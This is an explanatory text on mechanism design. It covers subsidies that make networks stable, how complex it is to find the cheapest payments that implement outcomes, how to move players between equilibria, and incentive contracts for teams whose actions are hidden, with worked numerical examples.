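Augustine and colleagues prove that when every user wants to reach the same point, a subsidy of 1/e of the cheapest network's cost, about 37%, is always enough to make that network an equilibrium, and some networks need that much. If the authority must pay for each link in full or not at all, some networks need 61%.

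A longer row of houses shows where 1/e comes from. Suppose there are *n* houses, every cable costs 1, and the last house could connect directly for barely more than 1. The last house pays 1/*k* for a cable that *k* houses share. If the authority pays for the last *m* cables, the last house's bill is 1/(*m* + 1) + … + 1/*n*, which is close to the natural logarithm of *n*/*m* in a long row. To keep the last house from connecting directly, that bill has to fall to about 1, so *m* must be about *n*/e.

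The share compares the authority's spending with the cost of the network, not with what the subsidy saves. In the row of three houses, the authority spends 4 to prevent a waste of 1. The whole 4 is a transfer to the households, which together pay 14 instead of 19. The subsidy may still be worthwhile, but the 22% share doesn't show whether it is.

### A budget for changing incentives in a network

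Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, ask whom a planner should target when people's efforts affect one another. Person *i* gets a return bᵢ on each unit of effort, plus an amount that depends on the neighbours' efforts. The planner can change the returns from their original values b̂ᵢ within a budget C:

> (b₁ − b̂₁)² + … + (bₙ − b̂ₙ)² ≤ C

Because the changes are squared, doubling the change for one person uses four times as much of the budget. This encourages the planner to spread the changes across people.

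Suppose three people stand in a line, and each one's best effort equals their own return plus half the total effort of their neighbours. All returns start at zero, and the planner has a budget of 100. Efforts are strategic complements because each person's effort encourages their neighbours to do more. Galeotti and colleagues show that the planner should then raise returns in proportion to each person's eigenvector centrality, a score proportional to the sum of their neighbours' scores. In this example, the planner raises the middle person's return by 7.07 and the others' by 5 each.

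The efforts become 24.1 in the middle and 17.1 at the ends. The total payoff in this model is half the sum of the squared efforts, which comes to 583. Using the same budget to raise only the middle person's return, by 10, would produce a total payoff of 300.

If one person's effort discourages their neighbours' effort, as when competing firms invest, the planner should instead push neighbours in opposite directions. Suppose each unit of effort lowers a neighbour's best effort by half a unit. Raising all three returns as before then adds only 4.1 to the middle person's effort and 2.9 to each of the others', because the increases work against each other. Lowering the middle return by 7.07 and raising the others by 5 reduces the middle person's effort by 24.1 and increases each of the others' by 17.1. Less effort in the middle encourages more at the ends, which discourages the middle further.

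These simple patterns are nearly optimal only when the budget is large. With a small budget, the best plan also depends on people's initial returns. A network of two loosely connected communities needs a larger budget before the simple pattern becomes nearly optimal, because concentrating on one community can be almost as effective as concentrating on the other.

Squaring the changes when measuring cost also affects whom the planner should target. If the cost were the plain sum of the changes, the planner should target a single person. With that sum limited to 10, raising the middle return by 10 still gives a total payoff of 300, while spreading the 10 in the earlier proportions gives only 200.

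Galeotti and colleagues justify the squares with a case in which a planner pays people to switch from one action to another. People who are almost indifferent need the smallest payments, and each further person needs a little more. If the payments needed rise steadily from zero to *y*, they add up to y²/2. To spend only this much, the planner must know exactly how much each person needs. Paying everyone who switches the same rate *y* would cost twice as much, even before counting payments to people who would have acted anyway (see "What happens when people are paid to change").

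The squared budget is a poor estimate of what an ordinary subsidy per unit of effort would cost. If the planner in the first example raised the returns by paying people 7.07 or 5 per unit, it would owe 341 at their new effort levels, whereas the formula gives a cost of 100. These payments would also make up more than half of the total payoff of 583. The squared budget fits better when the planner changes the returns themselves, for instance through training where each further improvement is harder to achieve.

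### When two measures disagree

One-time cost and per-play cost rank the offers to the two robbers in opposite orders. One-time cost adds up the promises in every cell. Capone's promises total 6, with 1 for each robber if both stay silent and 2 in each of the two cells where only one does. The police's promises total 14, with two of 5 and two of 2. Per-play cost counts only what is paid each time, which is 2 for Capone and nothing for the police.

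Making the promises smaller wouldn't reverse either ranking. Capone could get by with changes of just over 4 and the police with just over 10, but Capone would still have to pay 2 when both robbers stayed silent. If arranging a unit of change cost as much as a unit of payment, the original offers would each cost 14 in total after four pairs of robbers, and the police's offer would be cheaper from the fifth pair on.

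## Computing the cheapest change

A designer who wants one particular outcome can find its price by adding up the most each player could gain by deviating from it alone. If two players have 100 strategies each, one pass through the 10,000 cells of the payoff table finds each player's best payoff against each choice by the other, and a second pass gives the price of every outcome. Bringing about some outcome in an acceptable set can cost much less than bringing about any particular one of them, but the cheapest promises for a set are far harder to find.

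### Choosing which strategy beats which

In the earlier game with four target outcomes, the designer wanted player 1 to choose C or D and player 2 to choose W or X. These are player 1's payoffs if player 2 complies:

| | W | X |
|---|---|---|
| A (unwanted) | 20 | 11 |
| B (unwanted) | 11 | 20 |
| C (wanted) | 19 | 10 |
| D (wanted) | 10 | 19 |

For each unwanted strategy, the designer must choose a wanted strategy to dominate it. The earlier promises made C dominate A and D dominate B, for a payment of 1 to player 1. To dominate both A and B, C would have to be worth 20 against both W and X, so the designer would have to pay player 1 a sum of 10 when player 2 chose X.

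Matching each unwanted strategy with a wanted one determines the payments. In each target outcome, the designer pays the player just enough for the wanted strategy to do as well as the best unwanted strategy matched with it. In other outcomes, the designer can promise large sums that it won't have to pay. The designer therefore needs to find the cheapest matching. Each player here has only four possible matchings, but a player with 50 wanted and 50 unwanted strategies has about 10⁸⁵.

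The designer can't always solve the problem one player at a time, because the payments to all players in an outcome add up. A payment of 5 to player 1 matters less in an outcome where player 2 gets nothing. If the designer doesn't need every target outcome to remain possible, it must also choose which ones to keep.

### A proof and two algorithms that failed

In 2004 Monderer and Tennenholtz published a proof that this problem is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, such as Sudoku on a board of any size. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether such a method exists is an open question, known as P versus NP.

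The 2004 proof turned a logical formula into a game. The designer was meant to be able to implement the target set at a cost of 2 only if the formula could be made true. Eidenbenz and colleagues found that the designer could do so even when it couldn't, because some of the acceptable outcomes always cost just 1.

Monderer and Tennenholtz also offered a fast algorithm for exact implementation, in which every target outcome must remain possible. It raised the payments in the target set step by step until every unwanted strategy was dominated. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a game in which this algorithm results in a payment of 5 although 3 is enough, because it raises some payments unnecessarily. They replaced it with a slower algorithm that tries every matching.

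Chen and colleagues found a flaw in the replacement too. Suppose player 1's first strategy always earns 1 more than the second, and the designer wants both to remain possible. The algorithm stops when no unwanted strategies are left. Here there are none to begin with, so it stops without adding any payments, and the second strategy remains dominated.

Chen and colleagues repair this by assigning each wanted strategy a different combination of unwanted choices by the other players. A large enough payment, promised only for that combination, makes the strategy the best reply to it, so no other strategy can dominate it. The promise costs nothing because the combination never occurs. The repair is certain to work only if there are at least as many such combinations as wanted strategies. The corrected algorithm still goes through all the matchings, so it's practical only for small games.

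### What makes the problem hard

Eidenbenz and colleagues proved that it is hard to find the lowest uniform cost, which averages over the outcomes that remain possible, but they couldn't prove the same for the lowest worst-case cost. Their proof starts from set cover, a known NP-hard problem that asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. For example, the items might be the numbers 1 to 5 and the sets {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3}.

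In the corresponding game, player 1 has an unwanted strategy for each number and a wanted strategy for each set. The designer can make a set's strategy dominate the strategies for all its numbers by promising a payment of 1 in a particular column. The designer therefore spends least by paying for the fewest sets that together contain every number, in this case {1, 4} and {2, 3, 5}. Set cover is also hard to approximate, so unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee an average cost within a fixed multiple of the lowest.

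In 2016 Deng, Tang and Zheng proved that the worst-case problem is NP-hard for six players, or for two if the definition of dominance allows for random choices. Both results needed a positive budget. Chen and colleagues then proved that it is NP-hard for two players without randomisation, even when the designer's budget is zero.

The proof uses the puzzle of whether a teacher, given a list of children and a list of possible teams of three, can choose teams so that every child is in exactly one. In the game, naming a child alone is an unwanted strategy, and naming a child together with a possible team that includes that child is a wanted one.

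Suppose Ann could join team 1 or team 2. Player 1 gets a payoff from naming "Ann" if player 2 names either team, with Ann or with another member. Player 1 gets a payoff from naming "Ann, team 1" only if player 2 names team 1. To make "Ann, team 1" dominate "Ann", the designer has to promise player 1 a reward in case player 2 names team 2. With no budget, the designer can make that promise only if player 2 will never name team 2. Choosing team 1 for Ann therefore also rules out team 2 for its other members. The designer can't leave any child out, because player 2 does best by naming the child who comes after player 1's on the list. The designer can therefore implement the wanted strategies for free only if the teacher's puzzle has a solution.

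Exact implementation is also NP-hard, even with two players and a budget of 1. To show this, Chen and colleagues use the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match (strictly, they colour networks, and every map can be represented as one). Each country is an unwanted strategy, and each pairing of a country with a colour is a wanted one. Making "France, red" dominate "France" amounts to colouring France red. If the designer also colours neighbouring Spain red, it owes each player 1 in some outcome, which exceeds the budget.

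Hardness results like these concern the worst cases, and a designer can still solve a small table by checking every possibility. But with many players, the problem remains NP-hard even when each player has only two strategies and is affected by only three others.

### Why some free outcomes are still easy to find

The problem is hard even with a budget of zero, although it is easy to check whether a single outcome is free, since that is true exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. With a single target outcome, each player has only one wanted strategy, which must dominate all the others, so there is no choice about which strategies to match or leave out.

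There is also an easy test for whether a larger set can be implemented for free, if every outcome in it has to remain possible. The test is the generalised Nash condition described earlier, which requires each unwanted strategy to have a wanted one that is at least as good when the other players stay within the set. Chen and colleagues state it for any set that costs nothing to implement, but they assume in their proof that the whole set remains possible. In the last section's example, the designer wanted customer 1 on the fast provider and didn't mind what customer 2 did. The test fails there because customer 1 prefers the slow provider if customer 2 chooses fast. Yet the designer can steer the customers to (fast, slow), which is in the set, for free.

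A designer who is willing to accept part of a set therefore has to look for a part that passes the test. If two players have 30 wanted strategies each, there are about 10¹⁸ parts to consider. Each is quick to check, but no known method always finds a suitable one quickly.

### Rewriting a zero-sum game

A designer who names one target profile avoids this search, even if the target involves random choices. Wu and colleagues consider zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They look for the smallest changes to the payoffs that make a chosen pair of random strategies the only equilibrium and put the average payoff in a chosen range.

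This is possible under two conditions: the chosen range must include a value strictly between the lowest and highest payoffs allowed, and both players must randomise over the same number of strategies. Suppose player 1 uses two strategies and player 2 uses three. Player 2's three probabilities have to satisfy only two equations, one making them sum to one and the other making player 1 indifferent between two strategies. If one set works, slightly different ones do too, so the equilibrium isn't unique.

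For a target in which player 1 uses probabilities **p** and player 2 uses **q**, the designer solves this problem:

> Choose payoffs R and an average payoff *v* to minimise the total change from the original game, so that
> every strategy player 1 should use earns exactly *v* against **q**;
> every other strategy of player 1 earns at most *v* − ι against **q**;
> every strategy player 2 should use gives player 1 exactly *v* against **p**;
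> every other strategy of player 2 gives player 1 at least *v* + ι against **p**.

The small margin ι makes the unwanted strategies strictly worse. The designer also keeps *v* and the payoffs within their permitted ranges. All these conditions are linear and the total change is a convex function, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard software can find it efficiently.

The finger game Morra from the last section, which the designer wants to make fair without changing how people play, shows how this works. If player 1 loses *t* instead of 3 for an odd total, the conditions fix the two prizes, originally 2 and 4, at 5t/7 and 7t/5. The designer has only *t* left to choose:

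| Loss for an odd total | Prize for two single fingers | Prize for two pairs of fingers | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.143 | 4.2 | 0.343 |
| 2.857 | 2.041 | 4 | 0.327 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 3.92 | 0.48 |

The total change is smallest at *t* = 20/7, or about 2.857, which gives the fair version described earlier.

These conditions make the target an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. For example, a designer may want both players in a two-by-two game to choose at random with equal odds. If every payoff is zero, the game already meets the conditions, but every other way of playing is also an equilibrium.

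A unique equilibrium also requires that a matrix built from the payoffs of the strategies in use be invertible. That condition isn't convex, so Wu and colleagues first solve the problem without it, then add a small random multiple of a game whose only equilibrium is the target. For the table of zeros, this could be matching pennies with stakes of 0.001, which makes equal odds the only equilibrium and changes the payoffs by 0.004 in total.

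The multiple must be random because a fixed one could cancel part of the solution. If the solver had returned matching pennies with stakes of −0.001, adding stakes of 0.001 would produce the table of zeros. Only a few multiples can cause this failure, so a random choice avoids them with probability one. The margin and the random addition may leave the final cost slightly above the minimum. Wu and colleagues extend the method to games with several stages.

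### Payoffs from a short list

If payoffs can be any number, there may be no cheapest solution. For example, the pessimistic designer's bonus must exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to it. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only payoffs from a fixed list, so the smallest possible gap is one step on the list.

In a zero-sum game, player 1's payoff in the target cell must be higher than in the other cells in its column, or player 1 would switch. It must also be lower than in the other cells in its row, or player 2 would switch. This takes at least three different payoffs, and three are always enough. When the designer can set each player's payoffs separately, the minimum is two.

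In one of their examples, the allowed payoffs are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and player 1 starts with these:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the designer wants (top, left). Player 2 already does better with left, but player 1 is indifferent between top and bottom. The algorithm tries each allowed payoff in the target cell and changes the other cells only as much as necessary:

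| Payoff at (top, left) | Payoff needed at (bottom, left) | Payoff needed at (top, right) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Below −1: not allowed | 2 | Impossible |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Above 2: not allowed | Impossible |

There are two cheapest solutions. The designer can raise the target cell to 1 or lower the cell below it to −1. The cell at (bottom, right) doesn't affect whether either player would leave the target, so it stays at 0. If 0 weren't an allowed payoff, the algorithm would round it to the nearest allowed one.

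The full algorithm saves time by starting with the highest payoff for the target cell and updating the cost as it works downwards, instead of rebuilding the table each time. For a fixed list of payoffs, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells. A designer who hasn't settled on a target can repeat the calculation for every cell and compare each outcome's value with its cost. Han and colleagues tested the algorithm on random six-by-six games with ten allowed payoffs. It found the same costs as a general-purpose integer programme, and the target was always the only Nash equilibrium.

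For games that aren't zero-sum, the algorithm solves a separate small problem for each player and each combination of the others' choices. These problems are easy, but there can be very many of them. A game with 20 players and two strategies each has more than a million outcomes, each with 20 payoffs.

Requiring strict dominance can also lead to unnecessary changes. Suppose player 2's dominant strategy is left, and player 1 prefers top if player 2 chooses left but is indifferent if player 2 chooses right. (Top, left) is already the only equilibrium, but the algorithm would still change player 1's payoffs to break the tie.

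### Moving from one equilibrium to another

When players are in one equilibrium and the designer prefers another, the designer may need to pay them only during the move, since nobody has a reason to leave the new equilibrium once everyone is there. *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies the cheapest way to make this move, with the switch from petrol to electric cars as an example.

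In their model, one player interacts separately with each member of a group. In every round, each player chooses a best reply to what happened in the previous round, unless the designer pays them to do something else. The payment must cover what they lose by not choosing the best reply.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build chargers for ten drivers. If it builds, it gains 1 for each electric driver and loses 1 for each petrol driver. If it doesn't, it gets nothing. A petrol car is worth 3 to a driver, and an electric one is worth 5 with chargers and 2 without. At first there are no chargers and everyone drives a petrol car. The government could change this in four rounds:

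| Round | Company | Electric drivers | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't build | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Doesn't build | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Builds | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Builds | 10 | 0 |

In round 2 the government pays five drivers 1 each to go electric. The company would now break even by building, so it is willing to do so in round 3. In that round the drivers are still responding to round 2's lack of chargers, so the government has to pay the same five again. In round 4 everyone goes electric without being paid. The total cost is 10, and no other route is cheaper. Paying the company to build first would cost 10 in each of two rounds, because the company would have to keep the chargers open until the drivers responded.

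To find the cheapest route in general, the designer can draw a map with a point for every strategy profile, where the distance from one profile to another is the payment needed to make that move. The cheapest route is the shortest path, which computers can find quickly if the map isn't too large. Since the drivers are interchangeable, only the number of electric cars matters, so this map has 22 points instead of 2,048. Huang and colleagues show that the method is fast if either the number of group members or the number of strategies per member is fixed.

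If both can grow, even deciding whether the move can be made for free is NP-hard. The proof uses the same kind of team puzzle as Chen and colleagues' proof. The result also rules out a fast method that always stays within, say, twice the lowest cost, unless P equals NP, because such a method would have to find a free route whenever one exists.

A fast method can still guarantee a cost within a fixed amount of the lowest. Huang and colleagues solve an easier version of the problem, in which fractions of a group member can choose each strategy, and then round the result to whole members. The maximum extra cost depends on the payoff tables but not on the size of the group, so it matters less when moving a large group already costs a lot. They also give a fast exact method for single-peaked payoffs, which rise up to a best strategy and fall beyond it.

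Some games over time have no final round, and players care about their average payoff. In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues study such games and give the designer a fixed budget for subsidies that players collect in particular states of a system. The designer might want a printer to keep serving every user who keeps asking for it. For goals of this form, finding subsidies under which some equilibrium meets the goal is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but proposed solutions are quick to check. Ensuring that every equilibrium meets the goal is believed to be harder.

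### Improving payments step by step

Thoma and colleagues give up the guarantee of a cheapest solution in return for a method that works on many kinds of problem. They train a neural network to propose changes to a game's payoffs. A second network, trained beforehand and kept fixed, predicts the correlated equilibrium the players will reach, and a formula scores the result for the designer. They then use calculus to work out how a small adjustment to the first network would change the payoffs, the predicted equilibrium and therefore the score, and adjust the network to improve the score. They repeat this over many random games.

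The tests of the method covered three tasks in two-player games with up to 16 strategies each. In the first, an employer offers payments that depend on results. In the second, a designer taxes players for their choice of machine so that the last machine finishes its jobs sooner. In the third, the designer invents a game whose equilibrium is as close as possible to a given pattern of behaviour. The table compares scores based on the predicted equilibrium with those from an exact solver, before and after a further search for small improvements.

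| Task and average score | Predicted equilibrium | Exact solver | Exact solver, after further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's gain (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Change in finishing time (lower is better) | −0.339 | −0.096 | −0.352 |
| Distance from target behaviour (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |

The interventions helped on average, but by much less than the second network predicted. According to the exact solver, 48% of the contracts left the employer worse off than offering nothing, and 43% of the tax schemes delayed the finish. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the training rewarded proposals that only looked good because of the second network's errors. They suggest continuing to train the second network on the games that the first one produces.

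The results were more reliable for coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to follow a recommendation before they see it. The employer's average gain was then 0.20, as measured by the exact solver, and 25% of the contracts were harmful.

Small steps can also miss a good solution because payments often have little effect until they reach a threshold. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting remains dominant if the bonus for cooperating is less than 1. A designer who raises the bonus from 0 to 0.1 sees almost no benefit, even though a bonus just above 2 would make both players cooperate. Thoma and colleagues argue that training one network on many games helps it avoid getting stuck in some of these cases, but they can't guarantee that it finds the best payments. The further search can't guarantee this either, because it starts from the network's proposal and looks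 only for improvements nearby.

A designer can at least avoid the harmful proposals by using an exact solver to compare each one with doing nothing. In the contract task, the further search also reduced the share of harmful contracts from 48% to 7%.

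## Paying for results when actions are hidden

Most of the designers discussed so far could see what each player chose, but an employer often sees only whether a project succeeded, which depends on luck as well as effort. The employer can pay for success, but this usually costs more than paying for effort directly, and in a team it may not get anyone to work.

### One worker

Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if a worker makes an effort and 0.4 if the worker shirks. Effort costs the worker 1. The employer offers a bonus *b* for success and, because of limited liability, can't fine the worker for failure. Working is worth 0.8*b* − 1 to the worker and shirking is worth 0.4*b*, so the bonus must be at least 2.5 to induce effort. At that minimum, the employer pays 2 on average, which leaves the worker a surplus of 1 after the cost of effort.

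If effort costs *c* and raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the general formulas are:

> smallest bonus = c/(p₁ − p₀)
> average pay = p₁c/(p₁ − p₀)
> worker's surplus = p₀c/(p₁ − p₀)

The surplus equals what the worker could expect to earn by shirking and relying on luck. If a shirker succeeded 60% of the time, the bonus would have to be 5 and the surplus would be 3. If a shirker never succeeded, a bonus of 1.25 would be enough and would leave no surplus.

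An employer who could impose fines wouldn't have to leave the worker a surplus. It could pay 1.5 for success and charge 1 for failure. The gap between the two outcomes is still 2.5, so the incentive to work is the same, but average pay falls to 1.

The surplus is only a transfer, but it can prevent worthwhile work. If success is worth 4 to the employer, effort raises expected revenue by 1.6 and costs the worker 1, for a joint gain of 0.6. But the employer would have to pay 2 to gain that 1.6, so it offers no bonus and the worker shirks.

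### Risk and neglected tasks

Pay that depends on luck is worth less to a worker who dislikes risk than steady pay with the same average, a problem that the economist Bengt Holmström analysed in 1979. Suppose a worker's satisfaction is the square root of their pay, effort lowers it by 1 unit, and another job would give them 2 units. An employer who could see effort would pay a steady 9, which gives the worker 3 units before subtracting 1 for effort. An employer who sees only results has to make success worth 2.5 units more than failure, and the cheapest way is to pay 12.25 for success and 1 for failure, an average of 10. The extra 1 benefits nobody, because it only makes up for the risk and leaves the worker no happier than the steady 9 would.

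Holmström showed that an employer can reduce this cost by also basing pay on any other information about effort. For example, if every salesperson in the region had a bad month, one person's poor sales were probably due to bad luck.

Measured results may also leave out part of the job. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a bonus for work an employer can measure draws effort away from work it can't. Suppose a teacher divides eight hours between test practice and encouraging curiosity, and pupils' progress equals the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. An even split gives 4 × 4 = 16. If a bonus for test scores leads the teacher to move three hours to test practice, progress falls to 7 × 1 = 7, even though test scores rise.

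Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus in jobs that mix measurable and unmeasurable tasks. The employer can also give the two kinds of task to different people, or not tell workers in advance which task will count, as teachers do with exam questions. Not telling them balances their effort across tasks but exposes them to more risk. Evidence on how people respond to real incentives is in "What happens when people are paid to change".

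### Two workers who rely on each other

Now suppose two workers share a project, and effort costs each of them 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.4 if only one does and 0.2 if neither does. For example, each worker might have a separate task, which they always finish if they work and finish half the time if they shirk. The project then succeeds 80% of the time if both tasks are finished and fails otherwise.

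If one worker works, the other can raise the chance of success by 0.4, so a bonus of 2.5 is just enough. The employer might offer each of them 2.6 to break the tie:

| | Worker 2 works | Worker 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 works | 1.08, 1.08 | 0.04, 1.04 |
| Worker 1 shirks | 1.04, 0.04 | 0.52, 0.52 |

Both working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking. A worker who expects the other to shirk can raise the chance of success by only 0.2, so a bonus of 2.6 isn't enough to make the effort worthwhile.

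To rule out joint shirking, the employer has to make at least one worker willing to work even if the other shirks, which takes a bonus of 1/0.2 = 5. The other worker can then count on a colleague who works, and needs only 2.5. Winter (2003) pointed out in *Incentives and Discrimination* that the cheapest reliable scheme can pay identical workers different amounts for doing the same thing. In this example, the employer's average payout rises from 4 to 6, ignoring the small amount needed to break ties, and all the extra money goes to the worker with the larger bonus.

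Halac's *Contracting for Coordination* describes such an employer as maximising the payoff it can guarantee across all equilibria. The guarantee is worthwhile if the bad equilibrium is likely enough. Suppose success is worth 20. The employer makes 10 with the unequal bonuses. With equal bonuses it makes 12 if both work and 3 if both shirk, so the unequal bonuses earn it more on average if the chance of joint shirking is above about 22%.

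The premium arises because the workers' efforts are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other works. If the chances of success were instead 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the second worker would add less than the first. Each would need a bonus of 5 to work alongside the other, and would also work alone for that bonus. Equal pay would then rule out shirking at no extra cost. *Asymmetric Treatment of Identical Agents in Teams* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) likewise finds that unequal treatment is best when efforts are complements, and equal treatment is best when they are substitutes or don't affect each other.

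Substitutes can still raise the designer's costs if the designer can pay only one side. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, considers a government that can subsidise a domestic firm but cannot practically tax its foreign rival. If the domestic firm produces more, the rival cuts back, which makes the higher output more profitable. But the firm may not raise its output if it doubts that the rival will cut back, so the government has to pay more to be sure of the higher output.

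An employer may avoid the problem by reorganising the work. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, gives the example of two consultants, Alice and Bob, who must prepare an analysis and a report. If Alice does the whole analysis and Bob the whole report, neither can achieve anything alone, and no bonus will make Alice work if she expects Bob to shirk. If each does half of both tasks, one person's work gives a 50% chance of success and both people's work guarantees it. A bonus of 2 each is then enough to make both work, whatever either expects of the other.

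Hatakeyama proves that an employer who can freely choose how effort affects success will have workers contribute equally and pay them equally. In the earlier team, raising the chance of success when only one worker makes an effort from 0.4 to 0.5 would reduce the total bonus from 7.5 to 6.67. Few employers have that much freedom, because some tasks are hard to split.

### When workers differ or care about fairness

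Equal bonuses don't prove that an employer treats workers alike. *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents* (Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan, 2023) gives an example in which a project succeeds only if two workers both finish their tasks. Working costs each of them 1 and guarantees that they finish. If they shirk, the first still finishes half the time and the second two-thirds of the time. The cheapest scheme that reliably gets both to work pays each a bonus of 3 if the project succeeds. That is enough to make the first worker work even if the second shirks, but the second works only because the first does. Being able to count on the first worker lowers the bonus the second needs, but the second's effort also makes less difference, which raises it, and in this example the two effects cancel out.

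Hoffman and colleagues use this idea to explain why players on a basketball team can get equal playoff bonuses despite large differences in ability. In the 2021–22 season, each player on the winning NBA team received $371,233. The model's predictions are quite close to the typical decline in productivity from a team's best player to its fifteenth. That makes the explanation possible, but it doesn't show that the league chose equal bonuses for this reason.

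Gueye, Quérou and Soubeyran (2021), in *Inequality Aversion and the Distribution of Rewards in Organizations*, find that workers who dislike unequal pay need larger incentives and may end up with more unequal ones. Suppose each worker in the earlier team loses 0.2 in satisfaction for every 1 of difference between their bonuses. The difference appears when the team succeeds, which makes success less attractive to both workers. The employer would then have to pay bonuses of 5.5 and 3 instead of 5 and 2.5. When workers are both averse to inequality and altruistic, rewards are always more unequal than among selfish workers, according to Soubeyran, Quérou and Gueye (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Distribution of Rewards*.

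### Divide and conquer

Economists use the term "divide and conquer" for paying one participant enough to act even if the others don't, and paying the others less because they can rely on the first to act. The discounts for telephone buyers had the same structure (see "Guarantees, refund bonuses and conditional bribes").

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied a principal who trades separately with several agents and can see what each one does. He asked what happens if the principal can't steer agents to the equilibrium the principal prefers or can't offer them different contracts. Each restriction reduces total trade if agents become keener to trade as others trade more, but has little or no effect if they become less keen.

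A seller can earn more by making the same agent two offers, so that he is both the first and the last to be won over. An abstract example in Chan (2025), *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, could describe a messaging app with two customers. The app is worth 1 to Ann if Ben has any version of it. The premium version is worth 2 to Ben if Ann has the app, and the basic version is worth nothing to him. A seller that offers each customer one version has to give Ann the app for free, because she can't be sure that Ben will join. It can then charge Ben 2. If it also offers Ben the basic version for free, or pays him a cent to take it, Ann can count on him to have some version and will pay 1. Ben then pays 2 for the premium version, and the seller earns 3, less the cent.

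These schemes depend on everyone knowing the first offer. If worker 1's bonus of 5 were secret, it wouldn't reassure worker 2. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when offers are public, but not when offers are private and an agent who gets an unexpected offer assumes that the others' offers haven't changed.

### Why the free promises no longer work

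In the two-provider game, the designer removed a similar fear for free by promising to compensate a customer if the other customer made the wrong choice (see "Promises that need not be paid"). An employer who could see effort could do the same here. With equal bonuses of 2.6, it could promise each worker another 0.5 for working while the other shirked. A worker whose colleague shirked would then get 0.54 from working and 0.52 from shirking. Both would work, so the employer would never pay the extra 0.5.

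An employer who sees only results can't make that promise. The closest it can come is to pay a worker when the project fails, but projects fail 20% of the time even when everyone works. The payment would also reward that worker for shirking. If the employer paid worker 1 an amount of 1 for failure, it would have to raise the bonus for success by 1 to preserve the incentive.

Fines could remove the premium. Worker 1 could receive 2 for success and pay 3 for failure, while worker 2 could receive 1.5 for success and pay 1 for failure. The gaps are still 5 and 2.5, but each worker's average pay is only 1. But worker 1 would lose 2 on average if worker 2 shirked, and so might refuse to sign.

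### Whom to pay first

When participants differ, the order affects the cost. Suppose two business partners value success at 1 and 2, effort costs each of them 1, and the chances of success are still 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. An outsider who can see effort offers each partner a subsidy for working that can't depend on what the other does.

A partner who may have to work alone raises the chance of success by only 0.2. One who can rely on the other raises it by 0.4. The subsidy has to make up the difference between this benefit and the cost of effort:

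| Who must be willing to work alone | Subsidy to the partner who values success at 1 | Subsidy to the partner who values success at 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner who values success at 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Partner who values success at 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

It is cheaper to start with the partner who cares less about success, because the other partner gains more from being able to rely on a colleague.

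Chan generalises this rule to weighted potential games, which have a single function of everyone's choices, called the potential. When a player switches strategy, their gain is the change in the potential multiplied by their weight. In this example, a partner's weight is the value they put on success. The designer should start with the player who has the lowest weight and work upwards. The first player then has a dominant choice, and each later player only has to trust the earlier ones to make theirs.

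Chan applies the rule to networks in which people benefit from their neighbours' activity. The designer should start with people who value these benefits little compared with how much they matter to others. Their number of connections doesn't matter, because a well-connected person gives more but also receives more. Connections did matter to the planner in Galeotti and colleagues' model, who had a limited budget for changing the returns to effort and paid close attention to them.

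Chan proves that the rule's contracts are best for any designer at least as pessimistic as one who expects players to reach the outcome with the highest potential, so the designer needn't expect the worst. But the rule can't reduce the premium in the team of identical workers, because their weights are equal and every order costs the same. Chan's designer also sees each player's action, which the employer can't.

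### Private bonuses

The employer can leave both workers unsure which of them goes first, instead of choosing the order. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) shows that this costs less and treats identical workers equally.

One version of their scheme uses the numbers from 1 to 11. The employer draws two consecutive numbers, such as 7 and 8, with every pair equally likely, and deals one at random to each worker. Workers see only their own number and bonus but know how the draw works. The bonus for success is 5 for number 1, 2.5 for number 11 and 3.33 for every other number, plus a little to break ties.

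A worker with number 1 works whatever the other does. A worker with number 2 knows that the other has either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Even if someone with 3 would shirk, the other works at least half the time, so effort raises the chance of success by at least 0.3 on average, and a bonus of 1/0.3 = 3.33 is enough. The same reasoning applies to number 3, and so on up to 10. A worker with 11 knows that the other has 10 and will work, so a bonus of 2.5 is enough.

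The two bonuses add up to 6.75 on average, compared with 7.5 under the public scheme. With a longer list of numbers, the employer can bring the total as close to 6.67 as they like, which lowers average pay from the public scheme's 6 to about 5.33. The employer saves money because giving the first worker a 50% chance of having a reliable colleague cuts that worker's bonus by 1.67, while making the second worker equally unsure adds only 0.83 to theirs.

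The scheme relies on a long chain of reasoning. Two workers with numbers 9 and 10 know that nobody has number 1. Yet each has to work out what a colleague would do, based on what that colleague would expect another to do, and so on down to number 1. If either worker doubts a link in this chain, 3.33 may not be enough.

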